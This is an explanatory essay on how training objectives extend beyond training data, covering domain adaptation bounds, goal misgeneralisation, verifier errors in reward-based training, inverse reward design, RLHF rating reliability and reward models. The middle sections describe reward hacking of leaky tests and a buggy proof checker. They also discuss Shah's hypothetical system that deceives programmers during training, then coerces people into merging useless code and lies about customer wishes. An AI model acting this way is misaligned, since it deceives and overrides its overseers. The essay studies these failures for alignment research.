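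The proof compares the trained filter with that best filter, *h*\*. On the new mailbox, the trained filter can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½*d* higher than on the old mailbox, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. The trained filter's error on the new mailbox is therefore at most its error on the old mailbox plus ½*d* plus λ, where λ is the sum of *h*\*'s errors on the two mailboxes.

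Suppose the trained filter makes mistakes on 2% of the old email, and ½*d* is 0.05. If the new user has the same idea of spam as everyone else, some filter might do very well on both mailboxes. With λ at 0.01, the bound is 8%. Now suppose that a fifth of the email in each mailbox is newsletters that the old users called spam and the new user wants to read. Every filter then gets the newsletters wrong in one mailbox or the other, so λ is at least 0.2 and the bound is at least 27%. The new user's unlabelled email could be identical in the two cases, so the engineers have to ask the user about some newsletters to find out which case they are in.

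Later work has improved other parts of the bound but kept this one. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) derives a version for filters that vote, and its corresponding term also cannot be estimated without target labels. About two thirds of the bounds in a table in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) include a term that cannot be estimated. The most recent version is in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026). The usual approach trains the best available classifier and bounds its error by its training error, a divergence and λ. Stavropoulos found a different training method that removes the training error from the bound and leaves the divergence, λ and a small remainder, though λ is unavoidable in the worst case.

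More unlabelled data would not help. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that return a list of plausible labels instead of a single one. They constructed pairs of situations with the same labelled training data and new inputs but different correct lists. Even unlimited unlabelled inputs would not show which situation holds. A classifier could still be sure to include the correct label by listing every label, but that list would be useless. Han, Qu and colleagues explain that assumptions such as covariate shift help by ruling out some situations that fit the data before anyone collects a new label.

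Engineers often estimate accuracy on unlabelled data with some success. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) use labelled training data to choose a confidence threshold, then predict that a model's accuracy on new data will equal the share of inputs on which its confidence exceeds the threshold. A confident mistake, such as classifying a chair as a cat, therefore raises the estimate as much as a confident correct answer does. Across several image collections and kinds of shift, their estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. They also proved that, in general, finding a model's accuracy without labels is as hard as finding the best possible predictor, so any such method must rely on assumptions about the shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*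 (2026) similarly criticises existing methods for taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions may be biased in exactly the conditions where people want an estimate.

Where correct labels exist, a method may need only a modest number of them. Han and colleagues give a formula for how many labelled examples their method needs from the new situation before it can do better than always listing a class. For ten classes, the formula gives 57 examples per class if the list must include the right label 90% of the time for every class, with 95% confidence in the result. Halving the tolerated error in the thresholds that produce the lists takes roughly four times as many labels. A hospital could collect these labels by following up its patients. The makers of the classifier of cats, dogs and birds could hire people to label 57 photographs of chairs, but would first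 have to tell them which label to give a chair.

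## Rewards computed by a program

When a chess game ends, a few lines of code check the final position against the rules and return a win, a loss or a draw. The code's only input is the game, so it needs no separate target. A reward that hand-written code computes in this way is called a programmatic reward. Other examples are game scores and the verdicts of proof checkers such as Lean.

The argument that nothing needs extending is strongest for rewards computed by a program. The rules of chess give a result for every finished game, including games unlike any in training. If someone shuffles the pieces on the back row before the start, the same definition of checkmate applies. The result is also correct, because the rules define winning and there is no further standard by which the checkmated player could have won.

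### The moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels of this kind, with a reward of 10 for getting the coin. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

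Two further experiments narrowed down what the agent had learned. The agent had a policy, which chose its moves, and a critic, a network that estimated future reward. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Langosco and colleagues also replaced the end wall with one the character could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached this wall, it ran through and kept going right, so the policy was not steering it to the wall either.

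Small changes to training prevented much of this. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level later collected coins placed anywhere.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how little the standard agent in *CoinRun* pursued the coin. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, by bumping into it on the way. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from being better at avoiding monsters.

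The agent received no rewards in these test levels, yet everyone who discusses the experiment says that it earned nothing when it missed the coin. One reason is that the game's reward depends on whether the character has collected the coin, wherever the coin is, so the same rule applies unchanged in the test levels. The rule also matches what the designers say the game is about, so the value it computes is also the correct one. Rohin Shah doubted that anyone knows what rewards designers "would have" given in new situations, but makes an exception for simple examples like CoinRun. When the objective is a program, Shah writes, the appropriate counterfactuals are "relatively clear, intuitive, and agreed upon".

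As in the maze with the red doors, this agreement depends on having the rule, since the reward signal from training also fits "reached the right-hand end". Armstrong and colleagues built a second agent that had to work from the signal. Their algorithm compared the situations that had earned rewards in training with unlabelled images from the test levels, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. Ordinary training had not settled which reward was intended, even after 200 million steps. One bit of human feedback, a choice between two pictures that showed what each candidate rewarded, did settle it, and the agent then got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

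People may also disagree about how the reward in a programmed game applies to new objects. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. This was a mistake if the reward was for lines, but not if it was for yellow things. If the reward was only for yellow lines, neither object earns anything. Langosco and colleagues call the behaviour goal misgeneralisation if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". The CoinRun test moved an object that the reward rule already covered, whereas this test introduced new objects, and somebody had to decide whether the rule covered them.

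### Tests written for one task

Developers now train language models on programming and mathematics with rewards computed by a program, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The program, called a verifier, returns 1 if it accepts the model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. For programming tasks, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones.

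A set of unit tests, with a time limit for code that never finishes, can score any program submitted for its task, but it doesn't provide a reward function for other tasks. For example, tests for a function that sorts a list might include the input [3, 1, 2] and the expected output [1, 2, 3]. A correct function for reversing a list would return [2, 1, 3] and fail. To reward code for a new task, somebody has to write new tests with new expected outputs, so the reward again depends on a source of labels.

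Even on its own task, a set of tests checks only a few inputs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks with an average of 3.1 tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds an average of 105.4 tests per task. Zhang trained the same small language model twice on 250 of the tasks, once with rewards from the original tests and once with rewards from the extra ones. In training with the original tests, 2,821 answers were rewarded but failed the extra tests. An audit found that about 48% of these answers were wrong. Some of the others failed because of quirks in the tests, so the larger set is also imperfect.

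*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) distinguishes the computable value, *R*(*x*, *y*), from the correct one, *c*(*x*, *y*). *R* is the verifier's output for answer *y* to problem *x*, and *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A "hack" is any pair for which *R* is 1 and *c* is 0. The analysis takes *c* as given for every pair, but in practice somebody has to decide what the task required.

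A wrong program that passes a fixed set of tests passes it every time, so training rewards the same mistake repeatedly, and these errors don't average out as random ones tend to. In Zhang's experiment, many rewards were incorrect but did little measurable harm. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on tasks kept out of training than the model trained without them. Zhang limits this finding to small models and short training runs.

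A proof checker covers far more than a set of unit tests, since Lean can check a proof of any statement written in its language. But someone has to translate the problem into that language first, and Lean checks the proof only against the translation. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of translated problems, along with modified versions of them. They found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, such as statements that were false or trivially true. Lean's conventions for division by zero and for subtraction are two sources of trouble. For example, Lean sets 2 − 3 to 0 for natural numbers, so a translation can change the meaning of a problem without causing an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe how an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of a translated problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős.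 Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the translation was weaker than what Erdős had intended.

### The robot and the lava

The code that scores a game can read the game's state directly. A robot's reward code instead depends on sensors and on software that interprets their readings, and engineers train that software on limited data too.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she trains a perception system to recognise those and defines the reward in terms of its output. When the robot comes across lava, the perception system returns a meaningless answer, like the classifier that had to call a chair a cat, a dog or a bird. The reward code turns this answer into an arbitrary number, and if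 the number is high enough, the robot drives into the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants rather than as its definition. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward the more she truly values the behaviour it leads to in the training environment. If that environment has no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there, so Alice might have meant either.

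The formal version uses rewards that are weighted sums. Each route has a list of features, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and each feature has a weight. Let *v* be the weights Alice wrote, *w* the weights she really wants, and φ(*v*) the average features of the routes that the robot takes in the training environment when it follows *v*. The probability that Alice writes *v* is

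P(*v* | *w*) = exp(β *w* · φ(*v*)) ÷ *Z*(*w*)

where *w* · φ(*v*) is the true value of the robot's behaviour and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each possible *w* in light of what she wrote:

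P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w* · φ(*v*)) ÷ *Z*(*w*)

P(*w*) is the prior, the probability of *w* before anyone sees what she wrote.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over 10 squares of dirt and the other over 6 squares of grass. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she writes the dirt reward. If she dislikes grass, with weights of −0.1 per square of dirt and −1 per square of grass, the routes are worth −1 and −6 to her. With β = 1, she would write the dirt reward 99% of the time. If she doesn't mind grass, and both weights are −0.1, the routes are worth −1 and −0.6, and she would write the dirt reward only 40% of the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she dislikes grass is now 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.40), or 71%.

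We can also add a weight for lava. Neither route crosses lava, so the formula multiplies this weight by zero everywhere it appears. Weights of −100 and +100 therefore fit what Alice wrote equally well, and the odds between them are the same as in the prior.

The robot uses this uncertainty to plan cautiously. It draws a sample of possible weights from the posterior, scores each square by the worst reward that any of them gives it, and takes the route with the best total. These scores need a common reference point, because rewards are only meaningful relative to one another. In preliminary tests, the average features from the training environment worked best as the reference point. Averaging the rewards across the sample would remove the caution, because the robot would act as if it were certain of the average weights.

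Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They counted how often the robot entered lava under four conditions:

| What the robot can detect | What goes wrong in the test |
|---|---|
| The type of terrain, including lava | The written reward does not penalise lava |
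| The type of terrain, from two sensors that agree in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| 50 raw measurements per square, scored by a linear formula | The formula was fitted without any lava |
| 50 raw measurements per square, which a classifier turns into a terrain type | The classifier has no category for lava |

For the last two conditions, the intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The linear formula came from 1,000 examples of those three terrains.

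Robots that used the posterior avoided lava much better than robots that took the written reward literally. The robots using the posterior did about as well with the linear formula as in the two easier conditions, even though nothing in their measurements was labelled as lava. The classifier made the task much harder for both kinds of robot. It assigned every square a familiar terrain before the reward was computed, so there was a fair chance that at least one lava square would be classified as the target.

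In inverse reward design, the written reward therefore has a value for every input, but the robot treats those values as informative for only some inputs. It can learn something about Alice's wishes from the rewards for dirt and grass, but for lava it has only its prior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution would also make the robot avoid good things that Alice had not considered, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer further questions would fix this, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed that approach. Alice's answer to a question about lava would be a new label. The method also needs a prior that includes a reward close to the true one, and there may be no such reward if rewards have to be weighted sums of the available features.

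### Whether the reward is missing or wrong

A defender of the original argument can reply that the written reward does have a value on lava, perhaps +0.7, even though that value is wrong because Alice would have wanted a large penalty. Engineers call this reward misspecification, and Langosco and colleagues cite *Inverse Reward Design* under that heading. Like Ngo, they distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation by whether the training reward gives the bad behaviour a high or low score, which requires the reward to have a value in the new situation.

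The defender uses "value" to mean a computable value, and "wrong" to mean different from the correct value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are concerned with the correct value, which nobody can work out from the code alone. Both sides agree that the code returns a number and that Alice would reject it. They disagree about which value belongs to the base objective. A robot that drives into lava for +0.7 is following its objective if that objective is the code, but not if it is what Alice wanted.

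Even the defender has to know what Alice would want on lava to call +0.7 wrong, and that isn't in the code. This is easy to overlook because everyone knows that robots should stay out of lava. In the example with the red line and the yellow gem, people would have to ask what was intended.

Training involved no lava, so issued and effective values don't support either side. The value the written reward gives lava can still matter later, because a Lavaland robot, unlike a CoinRun agent, uses the written reward whenever it plans a route.

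### Unfinished proofs that passed

Code can also return the wrong number without any faulty perception. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write proofs in Lean. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. When they tested the models on problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, the smaller model solved 13 problems that the larger one, almost a hundred times its size, had not. They noticed that the smaller model often used certain commands for the sizes of finite sets, and they presented this as a skill it had discovered through reinforcement learning.

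They printed two of these proofs, and both contain the command "apply?", which makes Lean search its library for a theorem that might help. People use it while working on a proof and then replace it with the result, so a proof that still contains it is unfinished. Users in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) found that a different Lean server did not accept the first printed proof as complete. *LeanTree* (2025) describes both proofs as incorrect and suggests that the smaller model might have learned to exploit the command.

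Ammanamanchi and colleagues attribute the error to a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0. In some circumstances, "apply?" reported success without the usual warning that the proof was unfinished. They count at least three affected proofs from Ren and colleagues, who used version 4.9.0 in their tests. If the same version also supplied the rewards in training, which seems likely, unfinished proofs could have earned a reward of 1. These wrong rewards would have made the model more likely to write such proofs.

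Similar errors have turned up elsewhere. The prover built for *LeanTree* found 12 incorrect proofs that an older interface to Lean accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a short, bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked.

In such cases, the reward that people describe and the reward that the computer calculates are different functions. Under the description "1 if the proof is valid", an unfinished proof gets 0, but the program that Ren and colleagues ran gave it 1. Someone who says that the base objective is the formula has to say which of the two they mean. Lean's developers did not have this difficulty when they fixed the bug, because whether a proof is complete depends on logic, not on what Ren and colleagues wanted.

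## Human ratings as events and as dispositions

When people supply the reward, there is no program to run on a new case. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. Raters rank several outputs of a language model by a criterion such as harmlessness. If several raters ranked the same outputs, developers combine their rankings, for example by majority vote. They use the results to train a reward model, a neural network that can score any text, and then train the language model to produce text that scores highly. Some related methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings.

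The raters' record of prompts, answers and verdicts is a partial function. It is undefined for new prompts and for most answers to the prompts it includes. Suppose raters ranked four answers to a prompt, each 100 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the record covers four of about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of that length.

In an example from Rohin Shah, a system that writes code builds a requested feature, and a programmer approves it. Shah asks what the reward would have been if the system had left the feature out to avoid a security vulnerability. The request came up in training, but no programmer judged that response to it. So even a model given only its training prompts can give answers for which no reward was recorded.

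The natural fix is to ask what the raters would have said, as in the proposal about InstructGPT's missing refusals. On this view, a rating is an event that reveals a disposition the rater already had, much as a glass's breaking reveals that it was already fragile.

### Useful code and merged code

Shah gives a longer example that challenges this repair. Programmers describe the code they want, and an AI system writes it as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared codebase. If a programmer checks the pull request and finds it useful, they merge it, and the system gets a reward. Throughout training, the programmers judge correctly. After release, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add only useless print statements.

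Whether this system is still following its objective depends on how we describe the objective. It could be "how useful the pull request is, as judged by a programmer" or "the probability that the programmer merges it". In training, programmers merged the useful pull requests and rejected the others, so both descriptions fit every reward the system received. The print statements on the farms score 0 for usefulness, so under the first description the system has abandoned its objective. Under the second, they score close to 1, and the system has achieved its objective on a very large scale.

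The two rules can also give different results without any coercion. If a company forbids merging in the week before a product launch, a programmer may find a pull request useful and still not merge it.

Shah gave this scenario to more than ten full-time alignment researchers, and most of them thought the designers had specified the objective badly. In a second version, the system had noticed that it was in training and wrote useful code to trick the programmers, while already planning the farms. Almost all the researchers thought this system had learned the wrong goal. But the second version only adds detail about the system's reasoning. That detail doesn't change any reward, and it can't determine the value the base objective gives to a coerced merge.

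Other forum users disagreed about whether the pull requests ever had a well-defined scoring rule. The AI safety researcher davidad had proposed treating a training objective as a function that scores a whole policy, including what it would do in rare situations that training never reaches. Training then estimates this function from a limited sample. A commenter on Shah's post saw two ways to apply the idea. The function might have been well defined by how people evaluate pull requests in normal circumstances, with training never sampling any abnormal circumstances. Or it might have been only the physical process of people dealing with the system's work and clicking "Merge", in which case the system optimised it well but it was the wrong function. The commenter preferred the physical reading and considered the scoring rule ill-defined in both versions of the story. Shah replied that the answer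 depends on how one defines the objective.

The physical reading describes what happened, since the computer received clicks and not judgements of usefulness. But someone has to decide where the process ends, for example whether it still counts as the same process if the system steals a programmer's password and clicks "Merge" itself. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo gives reward tampering its own category, but thinks that manipulating human supervisors is similar enough to other misbehaviour not to need one.

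The reading based on normal circumstances gives the verdict most people want about the farms, but nobody has written the function down. Davidad thought that proving anything about a policy's performance would require a formally defined objective, including a formal model of the world. A commenter on davidad's post thought it very likely that some policies could do harm while scoring well on such a function. Davidad agreed that this was true of most functions and regarded it as a fault in the function. Human raters would have the same fault because they can be fooled.

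### One pull request, several verdicts

To ask what a programmer would have said, we have to specify which programmer, with what information, after how long, and under whose influence. Shah's pull request that leaves out a risky feature shows how much the answer depends on these choices. Each row of the table after the first changes only one condition.

| Condition changed | What happens | Verdict |
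|---|---|---|
| None | A programmer reads the code for five minutes and sees that the feature is missing | Reject |
| Rater | A security engineer reads it and recognises the danger | Merge |
| Information | The programmer also receives a report on the vulnerability | Merge |
| Time | The programmer spends an afternoon on it and discovers the vulnerability | Merge |
| Influence | The system falsely claims that the customer no longer wants the feature | Merge |

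Ruling out manipulation removes only the last row. The other four rows describe honest reviews by competent people, and those reviews still disagree. In this example, the manipulated programmer reaches the same verdict as the well-informed one, but for a bad reason.

Developers make these choices whenever they collect ratings. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, raters saw only the two responses they were comparing, not the agent's memories or the long series of actions that led to each response. The time allowed matters too, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that time pressure encourages snap judgements.

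Influence is harder to exclude than the table suggests, because it need not involve lies. A programmer may come to like the system's style after working with it for a year, and someone must then decide whether to consult the programmer's old preferences or the new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines eight ways to define alignment when an AI system can change what people want, and suggests that there may be no definitive notion of the best behaviour in such cases.

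In a real experiment, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, came close to asking what programmers would have said. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. They mainly reviewed code written by AI, but METR also included 47 pull requests that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers, who did not know who had written what, said they would merge only 68% of these 47.

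About a third of the pull requests, then, were merged originally but rejected in the new review. The review conditions may partly explain this, since the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and METR told them to ignore the projects' testing requirements. METR also points to subjectivity in the final decision, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Whatever the causes, the original merge did not reliably predict a qualified reviewer's decision on another occasion.

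We can choose between the possible conditions by asking what the ratings are for. Coyne distinguishes three purposes. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The right rater is then whoever best imitates the designers, who can overrule any verdict they dislike. Raters may instead provide *evidence* about some fact, such as whether code is safe, which would favour the security engineer with a free afternoon. Or they may have *authority*, as a representative sample of the public with some right to decide how the system behaves.

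How much a hypothetical rating counts depends on the purpose of the ratings. If raters extend the designers' judgement, a missing rating matters little, because the designers could supply the verdict themselves. If raters provide evidence of a fact, that fact holds whether or not anyone rates the answer. If raters have authority, a verdict that nobody gave may have no force, just as a bill that a parliament would have passed, but didn't, is not a law. Coyne finds that developers rarely state the purpose, and a finished record of ratings may be compatible with all three.

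### Kripke's objections to dispositions

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about meaning in 1982. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents it with the example of someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. This person's past use of "plus" fits both addition and "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The problem is to explain what makes it true that the person meant addition, so that the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5. Kripke made two objections to the obvious answer, that the person was disposed to say 125. The first is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so a person's dispositions fit both addition and a function that differs from it only for those numbers. The second is that dispositions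 include errors. Someone who always forgets to carry is disposed to answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions determined meaning, 28 would be correct.

Both objections apply to ratings. No programmer could read a pull request of a billion lines, so programmers have no disposition to judge one as a whole. Raters also make systematic mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that raters are biased towards long answers, which look more helpful, and tend to prefer fluent answers that are wrong. If the correct value of an answer is whatever raters would say about it, these biases cannot be mistakes.

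The usual reply is to specify better conditions. The philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there intact. Perhaps people similarly have dispositions about numbers they will never reach. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without any change to its nature, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. Jared Warren dealt with errors by counting only the answers that a person gives reliably in normal situations, when nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that a clear-headed person who answers 125 might still mean some unusual function and be making a mistake. To rule this out, the definition of a normal situation would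 seem to need a clause saying that the person means addition, which is what the definition was supposed to explain.

Ideal conditions work better for ratings than for meaning in one respect. Warren wanted to explain meaning without presupposing any, but engineers can write "a programmer who is sober, rested and free from coercion" and rely on readers to understand it. This is enough for the farms, because programmers in those conditions would reject the useless print statements, and hardly anyone would dispute that their verdict is the one that counts.

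It is not enough for the pull request with the missing feature, because the programmer could be sober, rested and free both after five minutes and after an afternoon. Defining ideal conditions as those in which programmers judge correctly would require an independent standard of correctness, and engineers who had one could apply it to the code without consulting the programmers. They could avoid this circularity by listing the conditions in ordinary terms, but they would then have to choose between lists. Philosophers have the same difficulty with the view that something is valuable for a person if that person would value it under ideal conditions. *On the limits of idealized values* mentions several candidates for those conditions, including full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, and the end point of a long process of reflection or argument. These might lead a person to different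 values.

The training record gives no basis for choosing between the lists, since it contains only the verdicts raters gave in the conditions they happened to work in. Somebody has to stipulate which conditions count. The objective then has values for many more answers, but some of those values come from the stipulation rather than from anything the raters did.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models, with the training data in place of a person's past use of a word. One reply is that a training objective acts like a disposition and so covers new cases. They answer that this assumes the new cases follow the same patterns as the old ones. Kripke's solution was that an answer is correct if it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. Barman and colleagues contrast this practice with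 a benchmark, a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases. A finished set of ratings is also frozen. A team of programmers who keep reviewing code can discuss a strange new pull request and agree on how to treat it, but this would be a new decision, and they might have decided differently.

### Asking raters again

All of this supposes that a rater's disposition is definite once the conditions are fixed. Researchers can check by repeating a question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored information about the person and the other did not. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75, or 68.0%. Where they had originally called one answer "much better", the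 figure was 73.9%, and where they had called it "slightly better", it was 58.6%. (The others did not all reverse their choice, since participants could also say that the answers were about the same.)

The sample is small, but the comparison is unusually strict because the same people judged the same answers to the same questions only three days apart. If a person's earlier judgment predicts their next one this poorly, nobody can expect to do much better at predicting a judgment the person never made. The difference between strong and slight preferences suggests that raters have fairly definite dispositions about some answers and much vaguer ones about others.

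Changing the rater adds further disagreement. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. Jha then kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers still named opposite winners in 9.2% of these, which Jha treats as a minimum because the selection favours easy cases. In another collection, the designers of a benchmark and the experts they recruited named opposite winners in 8.5% of similarly clear cases, which is a problem for anyone who hires raters to apply the designers' judgement to new cases.

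Raters agree more in other datasets. In *PrivacyAlign*, two raters of the same pair agreed on the better response 78.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.606. Researchers usually call this substantial agreement, but the verdict still depended on the rater in more than a fifth of comparisons.

A defender of dispositions can accept these figures and say that the value of an answer is a probability. If a rater prefers answer A in three quarters of contexts, then 0.75 is a definite value, and the individual verdicts are noisy measurements of it. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is often the right way to treat a weak preference. But they object that the probability doesn't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a choice that follows the wording of the question or the order of the answers.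 Psychologists have long known, for example, that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". The probability also depends on which contexts we count and how often each occurs, so someone has to choose those as well.

Errors of this kind do not always cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A developer's choice of which raters to exclude can therefore change the values even for prompts that people have already rated.

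Averages over many comparisons can be steadier than individual verdicts. In both collections that Jha studied, switching from one group of raters to the other did not change the ranking of six language models. Jha calculates that this was partly luck, and that with twenty models the switch would almost certainly move at least one. Reward models are trained on the individual verdicts, not the final ranking, so Jha expects the disagreement to carry over into them, but has not tested this.

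## Reward models: a score for every text

The contrast between formulas and ratings no longer holds once developers have trained a reward model on human ratings. The network returns a number for any prompt and answer, whether the answer is a recipe, a page of random characters or a proof in a newly invented notation. It is a total function on the set of texts short enough to fit into the network. Unlike cross-entropy, it needs no target. It also gives the same answer the same score three days later, which many human raters do not.

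Even a network with random parameters has all of these properties, but nobody would use its scores to judge a chatbot. Developers train the network on ratings to make its scores correct. The usefulness of those scores depends on how far they remain correct beyond the answers people rated.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This gives a choice and not a score, so developers need an assumption that connects the two. They usually take it from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ on prompt *x* is

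P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

where *r* is the score and σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. If the rater chose *y*⁺ over *y*⁻, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

The loss is again cross-entropy, with the rater's choice as the target. Each training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one. The score of a third answer changes only because the same parameters produce all the scores.

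The loss depends only on differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant *C*(*x*) to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 thus means nothing by itself. Oprea and Bâra (2026) note in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a network trained this way learns how to rank two answers, but not what makes an answer good in an absolute sense. If both answers to a medical question are dangerous, the network still ranks one above the other.

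The free constant does no harm when developers use the scores to tune a language model. The model has to give some answer to each prompt, and the constant adds the same amount to the score of every possible answer.

### An answer nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Raters compare only A and B, and they prefer A 73% of the time. The best-fitting difference is

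*r*(A) − *r*(B) = log(0.73 ÷ 0.27) ≈ 1

We can fix the free constant by setting *r*(B) to 0, which makes *r*(A) equal to 1. The loss does not include C's score, so scores of (1, 0, −5) for A, B and C fit the ratings exactly as well as (1, 0, 5). Both sets of scores give an average loss of 0.58 per comparison, and more comparisons between A and B would not distinguish them.

The developers now tune a language model on these scores. They usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the same language model before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known solution. The ideal tuned model writes answer *y* with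 probability

π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*(*x*)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let the reference probabilities be 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and let β be 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Tuned with *r*(C) = −5 | 73% | 27% | 0.007% |
| Tuned with *r*(C) = 5 | 28% | 10% | 62% |

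The two reward models come from the same ratings, but one produces a chatbot that almost never writes C, and the other produces a chatbot that writes it most of the time. A score of about 0.62 would leave C at 2%, but the ratings support that score no better than the other two.

A heavier penalty reduces the difference. With β at 5, the tuned model would write C either 0.7% or 4.8% of the time. But it would learn less from the ratings people did give, since the probability of A would rise only from 49% to between 52% and 55%.

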